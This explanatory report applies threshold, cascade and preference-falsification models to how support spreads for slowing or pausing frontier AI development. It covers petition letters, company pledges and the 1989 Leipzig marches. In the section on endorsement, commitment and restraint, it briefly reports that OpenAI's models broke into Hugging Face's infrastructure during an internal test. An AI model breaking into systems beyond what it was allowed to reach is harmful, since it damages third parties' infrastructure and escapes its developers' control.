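# Threshold and Bandwagon Models of Support for AI Restraint

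## What it means to support AI restraint, and why people wait for others

AI restraint means deliberately slowing, capping, pausing or forgoing the development or use of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Campaigners and scientists called for it publicly in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, some legislators and the heads of several frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) had joined them. Much of this support is conditional. For example, a company would slow down if its rivals did, or an engineer would speak up if colleagues did. Sociologists and economists study conditional support with threshold and bandwagon models, which calculate how many people will eventually act from the number of others each person needs to see act first.

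### Forms of restraint and the people who might back them

A pause stops some or all development for a limited time. A prohibition outlaws a class of systems. A speed limit allows development but caps how fast capabilities may rise. Pacing, a word that spread through the industry in 2026, means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI progress without stopping it.

Somebody who backs one form of AI restraint may reject another. By September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a US senator, was pushing to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this the more extreme alternative to the companies' own plans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to align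 them (make them act as their makers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Sanders and Amodei both supported restraint, but knowing this would barely help predict which law each would vote for.

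Supporters also differ in what they can do. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a movement that calls on the public to demand an international agreement to slow AI. Members of the public can vote and march, but they cannot halt a training run themselves. Researchers and company staff can speak, refuse work or resign, and 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for US support in building the tools to pace AI. Chief executives can order a halt at their own company. Governments can order one throughout their territory, but officials also make appeals. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to pace development together. Each group watches a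 different set of others. An engineer looks to colleagues, a chief executive to rival firms and a government to other governments, so "enough others" can mean a few hundred people or two companies.

### Endorsement, commitment and restraint

An endorsement is a public statement in favour of restraint that does not commit the speaker to anything. For example, an hour after Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, 2026, Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". This was news because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but it did not limit what SpaceXAI could train.

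A commitment is a stated promise about one's own conduct, whether or not anyone can enforce it. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. No outsider could enforce this promise. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped the pledge.

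Restraint is something a developer does, such as pausing a training run. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training (a stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) for its latest deployment models. It also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety work. OpenAI did this without waiting for a rival. Its models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test in July, and its own tests suggested that a coming model might have "critical" cyber abilities. The episode shows that a developer can slow down alone for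 a while when the danger comes from its own laboratory. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would slow down alone to reduce a danger that all developers create.

A document can endorse one thing and commit to another. In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic, alone and at once, to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps to its safety practices. He also endorsed slower growth in capabilities, but that depended on later steps, which require agreement among companies and then among governments. A joint commitment does not have to involve restraint either. On September 29, 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead,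 project optimism and police yourselves".

The rest of this report depends on distinguishing these three acts. A thousand people may endorse restraint by signing a statement, but their signatures delay a training run only if someone with the power to delay it acts on them.

### Why a developer hesitates to slow alone

Anthropic said it dropped its pause pledge partly because of what its rivals were doing. One executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive was describing a collective action problem, in which a group would be better off if all its members did something, but each member loses by doing it alone.

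If one frontier developer slows down and the others do not, its next model comes out late, and customers, investors and some of its researchers move to its rivals. The danger that worried it hardly shrinks, because the rivals keep building the same kind of system. If all of them slow down together, each keeps its place and the danger falls for everyone. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, similarly argues that one lab could pause immediately, but that its pause would mainly change which company leads.

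Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their models at any time. Competition discourages them from doing so, as does a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Anthropic was also heading for a stock-market listing. Countries face the same problem. Amodei reckoned that democracies can slow only by as much as the lead that US companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed by more, the projects that kept going would pull ahead. Companies that slow together therefore still have to watch those outside the group.

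Some precautions are also impossible for any single company to take alone, however much it is willing to spend. When Anthropic (2026) explained its rewritten policy, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. RAND concluded that securing weights against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

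The AI companies' situation is only partly a prisoner's dilemma, though journalists often call it one, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, so a company would not want to stop even if it were guaranteed that every rival had. Anthropic claimed a different preference in its June essay, saying it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. A company with that preference needs assurance that the others have stopped, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma needs somebody to make it stop. The industry may well contain both kinds. Anthropic also warned that whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead, and that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

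A developer that would never slow down can also claim that it would if the others did, and nobody can disprove the claim while the others continue. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made roughly this charge on the day of Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show their statements to be a bid for regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the firms it governs) or an election-season stunt. The suspicion is reasonable, but the test is a poor one, because a sincere company might also refuse to slow alone, for the reasons above.

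A better test is how precisely a company states its condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for frontier developers, has a definite trigger. When one developer's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work. The others learn of it and pause related work too, and all resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. Anthropic accepted in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It did not supply those terms, and it described its own conduct as an expectation rather than a promise.

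### Waiting for company

Signing a statement is a much smaller step than halting a training run, but people hesitate to sign too. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. An engineer who warns of catastrophe alone may look disloyal or foolish, but is hard to single out among a thousand signers. Officials also find a thousand names harder to ignore, and some people treat the number of signers as evidence of whether the concern is justified.

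*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard description of this kind of waiting. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. One of Granovetter's examples is a boring lecture that people sit through impatiently because too few others have left. People stay at a dull party for the same reason.

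At a party of twenty bored guests, one has a train to catch and will leave whatever the others do, so that guest's threshold is zero. Another wants to leave but thinks it rude to go first, so that guest's threshold is one. The host's brother-in-law won't leave until most of the guests have gone, though he may be the most bored person there. A threshold reflects the drawbacks of acting as well as the desire to act, so someone with a high threshold may still strongly want to act.

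If the guests' thresholds rise in small steps, the guest with the train starts a cascade, in which each new participant brings in others whose thresholds are now met. The second guest leaves because one has gone, the third because two have, and the room empties although nobody has discussed leaving. A gap in the steps stops the cascade. If every remaining guest needs to see at least five departures and only three people have gone, the other seventeen stay, and the host may think they are enjoying themselves even if they would like to leave.

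Thresholds may also bunch together. Suppose most of the twenty guests at a party will leave only if about half the room does. If four people fetch their coats, they will feel conspicuous and sit down again, but if ten do, the rest will follow. Half the room is then the tipping point, the level of participation above which it grows by itself and below which it falls back. A critical mass is the smallest group whose joint action carries participation past the tipping point. If three easily led guests will follow any sizeable group, seven friends who agree to leave together are enough, though none of the seven could set this off alone.

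People join a bandwagon because others have joined, or because the side they are joining looks likely to win. A guest who is enjoying the evening but leaves because the crowd is moving on has joined a bandwagon. If a guest leaves with two others because they share a car, that guest also has a threshold but is not following the crowd.

All twenty guests at a party may be bored, and each may guess that the others are too, yet nobody leaves. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. When the host yawns and says it is late, the guests already know the hour, but each now sees that the others have heard the remark, and they start to leave. The *Statement on AI Risk* was published with the stated aim of creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. A public list of names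 can do this where an unpublished poll cannot, even if both record the same opinions. A short list can also hurt a campaign by making it common knowledge that few people would sign.

The example of guests leaving a party fits endorsement of AI restraint better than it fits restraint itself. Each departure makes the party duller for those who remain, so leaving becomes more attractive as others leave. But when some AI developers stop, the rest face fewer competitors, and continuing may become more profitable than before. The same chief executive can have a low threshold for signing a statement but be unwilling to stop a training run no matter how many rivals stop theirs.

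### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether support for restraint spreads. Theorists use formal models, including games in which members give something up to join a coalition, to work out when a cascade should start and when it should stall. Laboratory experiments show how people choose for small stakes under controlled rules. Surveys record people's private opinions and what they believe others think. Open letters, company statements, treaties and government declarations show who joined and when. News reports and company documents show what the signers did afterwards, including which training runs went ahead and which promises the companies kept. It matters whether each kind of evidence shows endorsement spreading or conduct changing.

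## Threshold models of how support spreads

### From thresholds to turnout

Granovetter's model calculates how many people will have joined by the time a cascade stops from each person's threshold. It does not explain where the thresholds come from. He illustrated it with a riot, but it applies to any choice between two options that depends on how many others have chosen each one, such as striking, voting for a candidate or signing a letter.

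In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot whatever the others do, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to a last person who needs to see 99 others riot. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so only one person riots.

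The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by a hundredth of a person. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. If most of one laboratory's staff sign a letter and almost nobody at another does, the two staffs may still hold similar views.

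The general rule needs two symbols. Let r be the share of a group that has already joined, and let F(r) be the share whose threshold is at most r. Everyone whose threshold the current turnout meets will join in the next round, so the next turnout is F(r). Turnout stops changing when

r = F(r)

A riot is in equilibrium when the number of rioters equals the number of people whose thresholds are at or below that number. In the first crowd, two people have thresholds of one or less, so the riot grows from one person to two, but in the second crowd only one person does, so it stays at one.

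An equilibrium is stable if a small disturbance dies out. When a few extra people join, they raise turnout past the thresholds of some others, and the slope of F at that point is the average number each extra person brings in. With a slope of 0.5, ten extra people bring in five, who bring in two or three more, for a total gain of about 20 including the first ten. If the slope is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last and the process settles. If it is above 1, each wave is larger, and turnout climbs until the curve flattens. Turnout can also collapse in the same way if people are free to drop out.

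When most thresholds bunch around a middle value, F is shaped like a stretched S. On a graph of F against the share that has joined, a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The curve starts slightly above zero, because a few people will act alone, but it rises slowly at first and soon crosses below the diagonal. Where the thresholds bunch, it climbs steeply and crosses back above the line, then it flattens and crosses a final time near the top. The low and high crossings are stable equilibria. The middle crossing, where the slope is above 1, is the tipping point. One group can therefore settle at either of two very different levels, depending on where it starts. The economist Thomas Schelling, working at about the same time as Granovetter, also found that such models can have several equilibria, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

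The spread of the thresholds matters as well as their average. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25, and varied the standard deviation, which measures the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, final participation rises slowly to about six people. Just beyond that value, it jumps to nearly 100. Solving r = F(r) confirms these figures. A standard deviation of 12 gives about four participants, and one of 12.3 gives nearly everyone. At 12, the curve dips just below the diagonal, which stops the cascade, while at 12.3 it stays just above the diagonal at that point. If the spread keeps growing, participation falls again, towards 50, because more and more people have thresholds that no turnout can meet.

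Thresholds in a real group don't follow a smooth curve exactly, and a gap between them can stop a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew groups of 100 at random from the distribution with a standard deviation of 12.2. A quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When they let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 percent, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled each gap. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. This suggests that a letter open to a whole profession for months could recover from a gap that would stop a petition within one team.

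### A letter with 100 possible signers

In an invented example, an organiser asks 100 AI researchers to sign a letter calling for a pause. They differ in how much company they want:

| Number of researchers | Other signatures each needs to see first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 18 | 20 |
| 25 | 30 |
| 25 | 50 |
| 20 | Would never sign |

Some researchers may treat earlier signatures as evidence and others as protection, but the arithmetic is the same. In a group of 100, five sign a letter at once, four more follow, and then another three. The letter stalls at 12 names because the next group will sign only once it has 20, even though 80 of the 100 would sign if enough others had. If it reached the tipping point of 20, the rest of that group would sign, then two groups of 25, bringing the total to 80.

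**More first signers.** Before the launch, the organiser phones eight of the 18 researchers with a threshold of 20 and persuades them to sign first. The letter opens with 13 names, the seven people with thresholds of 5 and 8 bring it to 20, and it then grows to 80. If the organiser had persuaded only seven of the 18, the letter would have stopped at 19. The seven people with low thresholds are the easiest to persuade, and recruiting them would let the letter open with 12 names instead of five, but it would still stall at 12 because they would have signed anyway.

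A running count of signatures can help the letter or hurt it. Suppose the letter's web page shows no total and each researcher hears about only half of the signatures. The launch with eight recruits reaches 20 names, but the others believe there are ten and hold back. A running count would carry the letter to 80. Granovetter noted a similar problem with family planning, where women who adopt it may keep quiet, so others do not know their thresholds have been met. If researchers instead tend to imagine twice as many signatures as there are, the original letter with no recruits would pass its tipping point because of that mistake, and an accurate count would stop it at 12.

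**A weaker text.** The organiser replaces the call for a pause with a call for research into how a pause might work. Signing now carries less risk, so every threshold falls by eight. Twelve researchers sign at once, which is enough to bring in the 18 who previously needed 20 names, and the letter reaches 80 signatures. But these signatures support a smaller request, and the keenest researchers may dislike the new text. If the five who would have signed the original before anyone else refuse to sign this one, only seven people sign at first, and the letter stalls with fewer names than the original received.

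The organiser collects signatures privately and promises to publish them only if enough people sign. A researcher who wants 20 others to sign can then do so without knowing how many already have. If the minimum is 21, either at least 20 other names will appear beside the researcher's own or nobody will see any of them. Thirty researchers sign on these terms, and after the letter is published, more people join in an open cascade until it has 80 names. A minimum of 51 would bring in all 80 before publication. Any minimum from 21 to 80 ends with 80 signatures, but a minimum of 15 fails because only 12 people would accept it, and a minimum of 90 fails because 20 people will never sign.

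Withholding the names until enough researchers have signed gets the letter past its tipping point without extra recruits or softer wording. It works only if researchers trust the organiser, because a leak would expose a few people who had agreed to be named only alongside many others. The organiser also has to guess researchers' approximate thresholds. Although signing does a researcher no harm if the letter never appears, some will not bother if they expect it to fail.

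### Who sees whom

The 100 researchers all see the same total, but most people pay more attention to those they know. Granovetter gave the example of a person with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. If this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result for most combinations of settings was a single rioter.

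In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied people who respond only to their own contacts and act once the share who have acted reaches a threshold. If everyone's threshold is 18 percent, a person with five contacts needs to see only one of them act, since one in five is 20 percent, but a person with six contacts needs to see two. Watts called people vulnerable if a single acting contact is enough to move them, which is true of a person with k contacts if their threshold is at most 1/k.

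A cascade that starts with one person can spread at first only through vulnerable people, so they have to be connected to one another. Consider following a link from someone who has just acted. It is more likely to lead to a person with many contacts, because more links end at that person. If the person is vulnerable and has k contacts, they act too, which exposes k − 1 others. The cascade takes off if each link leads, on average, to more than one newly exposed link. This gives the condition for a global cascade, one that reaches a substantial share of a very large network:

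Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, z is the average number of contacts, and the sum runs over all values of k.

The condition can fail because people have too few contacts or too many. With fewer than about one contact each, the network breaks into fragments. With many contacts each, one acting contact is too small a share of the total to move most people. For a threshold of 18 percent, Watts found global cascades when people had between about one and six contacts on average. Close to the upper limit, cascades were rare but very large. In one set of 1,000 trials, almost every cascade died out quickly and one reached nearly the whole network, although nothing distinguished its starting point in advance.

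An AI researcher may follow several hundred colleagues online. If the researcher's decision to sign depends on the share of those colleagues who have signed, one new signature among 300 will make no difference unless the researcher was almost ready to sign alone. Watts's condition applies only to tiny starting groups, so an organiser in a profession this well connected has good reason to launch with a long list of names. A famous first signer helps most where most people have few contacts and a handful have very many, and loses most of that advantage if everyone has a similarly large number.

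Even in a well-connected profession, an idea may spread much further than the willingness to act on it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguished simple contagions, which need one contact, from complex contagions, which need contact with at least two different people who have already adopted the behaviour. Repeated contact with the same person is not equivalent. An engineer can learn about a letter from one friend but may need encouragement from several people to sign it. Demanding, risky or controversial acts are especially likely to need this. Centola and Macy gave four reasons: some acts are more worthwhile when others join, several sources make a claim more credible, the participation of several friends makes an act seem legitimate, and emotion builds in a group.

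Suppose engineers at two companies will each sign only if two of their contacts have. A single friendship between the companies can spread news of the signing, but it gives an engineer at the second company only one contact who has signed. For signing to spread, two signers at the first company must both know the same engineer at the second, who then signs. A second engineer there can follow if they know that colleague and one signer at the first company. The bridge between the companies therefore needs three ties. In Centola and Macy's model, a behaviour that people adopt only after *a* of their contacts have needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, or six ties for three contacts and ten for four.

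This reverses the familiar finding that random links between distant people speed up the spread of disease and news. Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people with eight contacts each and gradually replaced local ties with random distant ones. When people needed two contacts to adopt before they would, a modest number of random ties helped, but once about a tenth of the ties were random, cascades abruptly began to fail. When people needed three, the limit was about 3 percent. Adding a few highly influential people did not remove the need for wide bridges. A campaign for a costly act, such as refusing to work on a training run, would therefore do better to build support within overlapping teams than to find one sympathiser in every company.

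*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) showed that this result depends on how strictly people keep to their thresholds. In its model, people who normally need two contacts to act could, very rarely, act after seeing only one. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, a chance of less than 1 percent was enough for distant ties to speed up the spread. Centola and Macy had also tried adding randomness, and distant ties still hindered the spread, but in their version people who had joined could drop out again. Whether people can drop out probably matters. Signatures usually stay in place, so occasional early signers accumulate and distant ties help. An engineer who refuses an assignment has to go on refusing, which is harder without colleagues nearby who do the same.

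### Whether the model can be wrong

A critic can object that nobody observes thresholds, and that some set of them can be found to fit any outcome. If a letter gathers 900 signatures, a theorist can say that the thresholds rose in small steps, and if it gathers nine, that there was a gap between them. Granovetter conceded part of this in 1978. He suggested inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they adopted something, and called the procedure tautological, although he thought it could show which kinds of people have low thresholds.

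People may also act at the same time without influencing one another. Granovetter cited the sociologist Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. After news such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, hundreds of researchers might sign a letter in the same week because each had read the news, and the signature count would look like a cascade.

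Even good records of who joined when can suggest a threshold where none exists. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) models many groups of 20 in which nobody has a threshold. In each group, the pressure to join grows in proportion to the number who have joined, but it is much stronger in some groups than in others. The pooled data showed a threshold-like jump because the groups where many had already joined were mostly those in which the behaviour spread easily. The same could happen with signatures pooled from several companies if staff at some of them are freer to speak.

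Thresholds are best measured before anyone acts. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked 399 people to choose between a sure 100 points and a gamble that paid 300 points or nothing. Each person said what they would choose for every possible number of peers taking the gamble, from none to all four, and real money depended on the answers. In 92.9 percent of cases the answers were consistent with a threshold, meaning that people never became less willing to gamble as more peers did.

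The thresholds also changed with the offer. When people could see that the gamble had a 90 percent chance of winning, those who would take it at all needed an average of 0.3 peers out of four. The average rose to about 1.6 when the researchers hid half of the odds, and was about 1.8 when people could see a 50 percent chance. If letters work in the same way, a weaker text will lower thresholds only if it stays clear, since vague wording would add uncertainty. The comparison is very uncertain, because Lazzaro and colleagues acknowledge that abstract lotteries may reveal little about public or morally charged acts, and that their method of questioning may have encouraged tidy answers.

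Researchers can also test the model on groups whose outcomes they did not use to build it. Granovetter reported such a test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before adoption, so they may have been results of it, which makes the model's success less impressive.

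The model makes testable predictions about letters. People's answers to the question "How many others would need to sign first?" should predict who signs early and how far the letter gets better than the average level of support does. If an organiser shows randomly chosen groups of researchers different truthful totals, such as the count from their own field or from the whole profession, the groups should sign at different rates. A few extra signatures should have a large effect near the tipping point and very little elsewhere. Laboratory experiments can test this last prediction more cleanly than the history of real letters can, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

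Evidence against the model would include people signing at the same rate whatever total they were shown, or signatures rising in proportion to the number of invitations. Granovetter said the model would in effect be falsified if most people's thresholds were 0 or 100 percent, because their behaviour would then not depend on others. For a letter on AI, this would mean that most people had decided whether to sign before seeing any names.

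The model also assumes that once enough others have joined to make joining worthwhile, it stays worthwhile as participation grows. Granovetter's exception was a diner who avoids both empty restaurants and those so crowded that the wait is unbearable. Similarly, a frontier developer might halt a training run once a few rivals had stopped, but resume when so many had stopped that it could take their customers. With such developers, the number pausing could rise and fall without settling, and a calculation based on one threshold per developer would give the wrong answer.

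## Following others for information or for safety

A researcher who waits for 20 names before signing a letter may want evidence that the letter's warning is sound, or may already believe the warning and want protection. A long list of names is much weaker evidence of the danger than its length suggests when people signed because they trusted earlier signers. If they signed because they were no longer afraid to, the list reflects what they already believed.

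### Copying as a rational choice

An informational cascade is a run of identical choices in which later people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how such a run starts. Their model can describe researchers deciding one at a time whether to sign a letter warning of a danger that is as likely to be real as not. Each researcher sees all earlier decisions and cares only about being right. Each also has one piece of private evidence, such as an unpublished test result, that points to the right answer two times in three.

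The first researcher signs because their own evidence supports the warning. Everyone else can infer this, so they raise their odds that the danger is real from even to 2 to 1. If the second researcher's evidence also supports the warning, they sign too. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and the second researcher flips a coin.

The third researcher sees two signatures. If the danger is real, the chance of this is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. If it is not real, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. Two signatures therefore put the odds at 5 to 2 in favour of the warning. Contrary evidence of their own would only halve the odds, to 5 to 4, so the third researcher signs whatever their own evidence. The fourth researcher knows this and so learns nothing from the third signature. The signatures still put the odds at 5 to 2, so the fourth researcher also signs,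 as does everyone who follows.

Two refusals at the start would set off a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two researchers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. When the danger is real, the first two both sign with probability 5/9, both refuse with probability 2/9, and disagree with probability 2/9. The herd therefore settles on the wrong answer 2 times in 7. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 1 time in 3, which is only slightly more often.

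A list of 1,000 names that grew in this way is no stronger evidence than a list of two, because the odds that the danger is real are still 5 to 2, or about 71 percent. If the same 1,000 people had decided without seeing one another's choices, about 667 would have signed if the danger was real and about 333 if it was not, and anyone who counted the names would be almost certain which was true.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and restaurant A has a slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first's, so the second person goes by reputation and also chooses A. This is sensible for the second person, but it hides their evidence for B from the other 98,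 who choose A too. Banerjee called this harm to others the herd externality.

People who understood this might all agree beforehand to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. An organiser who privately collects signatures for a letter before its launch does much the same, if each person decides without knowing who else has signed. The names on the letter at launch are then better evidence than names added later.

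### Why such a herd breaks easily

In the letter example, a published report that the danger is not real would make researchers use their own evidence again, even if thousands had already signed. Those whose evidence supported the warning would go on signing, and the rest would stop. Such reports would need to be right only slightly more than five times in nine, because a researcher whose own evidence points against the warning would put the odds that the danger is real at only 5 to 4.

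Public evidence can also correct a mistaken herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each person's private evidence is right three times in four, the herd is right about 81 percent of the time after 1,000 people have decided. One public report, no more reliable than a single person's evidence, raises this to 86 percent on average, and ten raise it to 98 percent. If AI researchers are copying one another, a few published test results would inform the public better than several hundred extra signatures.

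Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible historical example, but it is less clear-cut. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later because the villagers thought it tasted worse. The reversal was rapid, but the villagers had learned a good deal about the corn by eating it.

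A herd can also rest on one person's evidence. If the first signer is slightly better informed than everyone else, the second defers to them, and so do all the others. In the model, everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first signer were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then rely on their own judgement. An organiser can therefore get a longer list by asking the most respected scientist first, but asking that scientist last would reveal more about what scientists know.

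Researchers in the model see every refusal, but a real letter's web page shows only signatures, and 1,000 names might come from 1,200 readers or from 200,000. Real researchers also read many of the same papers, so their evidence overlaps, and even 1,000 independent decisions would not amount to 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.

Critics of the herding models pointed out that herds disappear if people can choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest, because others can learn more from the amount about what each person knows. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, replied that herds return once investors can choose when to invest. The criticism matters less for letters, since signing is a yes-or-no choice. But it suggests that a survey asking experts how likely they think a catastrophe is would reveal more than a petition.

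### Keeping quiet

A letter can also grow quickly for reasons other than copying. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, because of social or professional pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain revolutions. In Kuran's model, people gain something from being known to hold a popular view and lose something when they publicly go against their private view, the one they would express in a secret ballot. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because one voice among many hardly matters.

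The simplest version of this gives each person a threshold. Let S be the share of people who publicly support a cause, and let x be how strongly a given person supports it in private, from 0 to 1. If reputation and integrity count equally, speaking for the cause is worth S + x to that person, and speaking against it is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person will speak for it when

x > 1 − S

Someone whose private support is 0.8 will therefore wait until more than a fifth of the others have spoken, and someone at 0.5 will wait until more than half have. If the penalty for speaking fell, both thresholds would fall too, even though neither person's private support had changed.

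Private opinion can therefore change a great deal without anyone noticing. In one of Kuran's illustrations, a fifth of the population wholeheartedly supports the opposition in private, but nobody says so because nobody else does. Two other societies are equally silent, and an observer could not tell them apart. In one, the opposition will grow only if people come to believe that more than half the population supports it, while in the other a fifth is enough. Growing discontent can make change easier to start, but in this model it cannot start change by itself. Either people must come to expect more support for the opposition, or the rewards and penalties for speaking must change.

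This is why sudden shifts surprise even people with a lot at stake. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled opposition leader, told close associates that the Shah would survive. After a revolution, people speak freely about grievances they had hidden, and historians can easily find causes that make it look inevitable. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about the chance of a successful uprising. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer model of the theory that, with some refinements, produces rare but sweeping cascades. The likelihood of these cascades depended partly on how much people knew about the state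 of the whole system.

An AI company's staff could similarly grow more worried for a year while the number of public critics stayed the same. But contented staff would be silent too, so a claim of hidden worry needs evidence besides silence. For AI researchers, such evidence comes mainly from anonymous surveys that compare people's own opinions with what they think others believe.

### Leipzig, 1989

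In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt, which the regime put down violently. East Germany had no more mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig began to march on Monday evenings. About 5,000 marched on the first Monday, according to *September 25, 1989*, a page from Leipzig's Runde Ecke museum. Runde Ecke puts the next march at up to 20,000. On October 9 at least 70,000 marched, and the authorities withdrew the 8,000 security personnel waiting for them. A week later there were 120,000 marchers, according to Runde Ecke. *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives an estimate of 250,000 for the following Monday. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

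Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied all 42 Monday demonstrations in East Germany from 1989 to 1991, which came in five cycles. On her account, the regime could not survive once the marches made public some of what people had privately known about how bad it was. The demonstrations then slowly died out because they had less left to reveal. East Germany also had anonymous polls, but these were much less visible than a crowd in the city centre, and Lohmann thought their results had a negligible effect on events because most of the public did not know about them.

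The marches show people losing their fear as well as learning from one another. After October 9, anyone in Leipzig could see that the police might not attack a large march. Other changes that autumn affected everybody at the same time. Tens of thousands of East Germans had left for the West through neighbouring countries during the summer, and Runde Ecke says this exodus prompted more people to protest openly. Turnout would probably have grown somewhat even if no marcher had influenced another.

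People may also march because they think their own presence could decide the outcome, a motive that Kuran's model leaves out. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) describes ten people living under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Everyone would gain equally from its fall, but each has a private cost of taking part. If nobody expects the others to act, nobody does, and the regime survives. If people expect a fair number to act, each takes part with a probability of about 28 percent, and the regime falls about 57 percent of the time. One person rarely makes a difference in a crowd of 300,000, but one senior researcher might if a training run depends on only ten.

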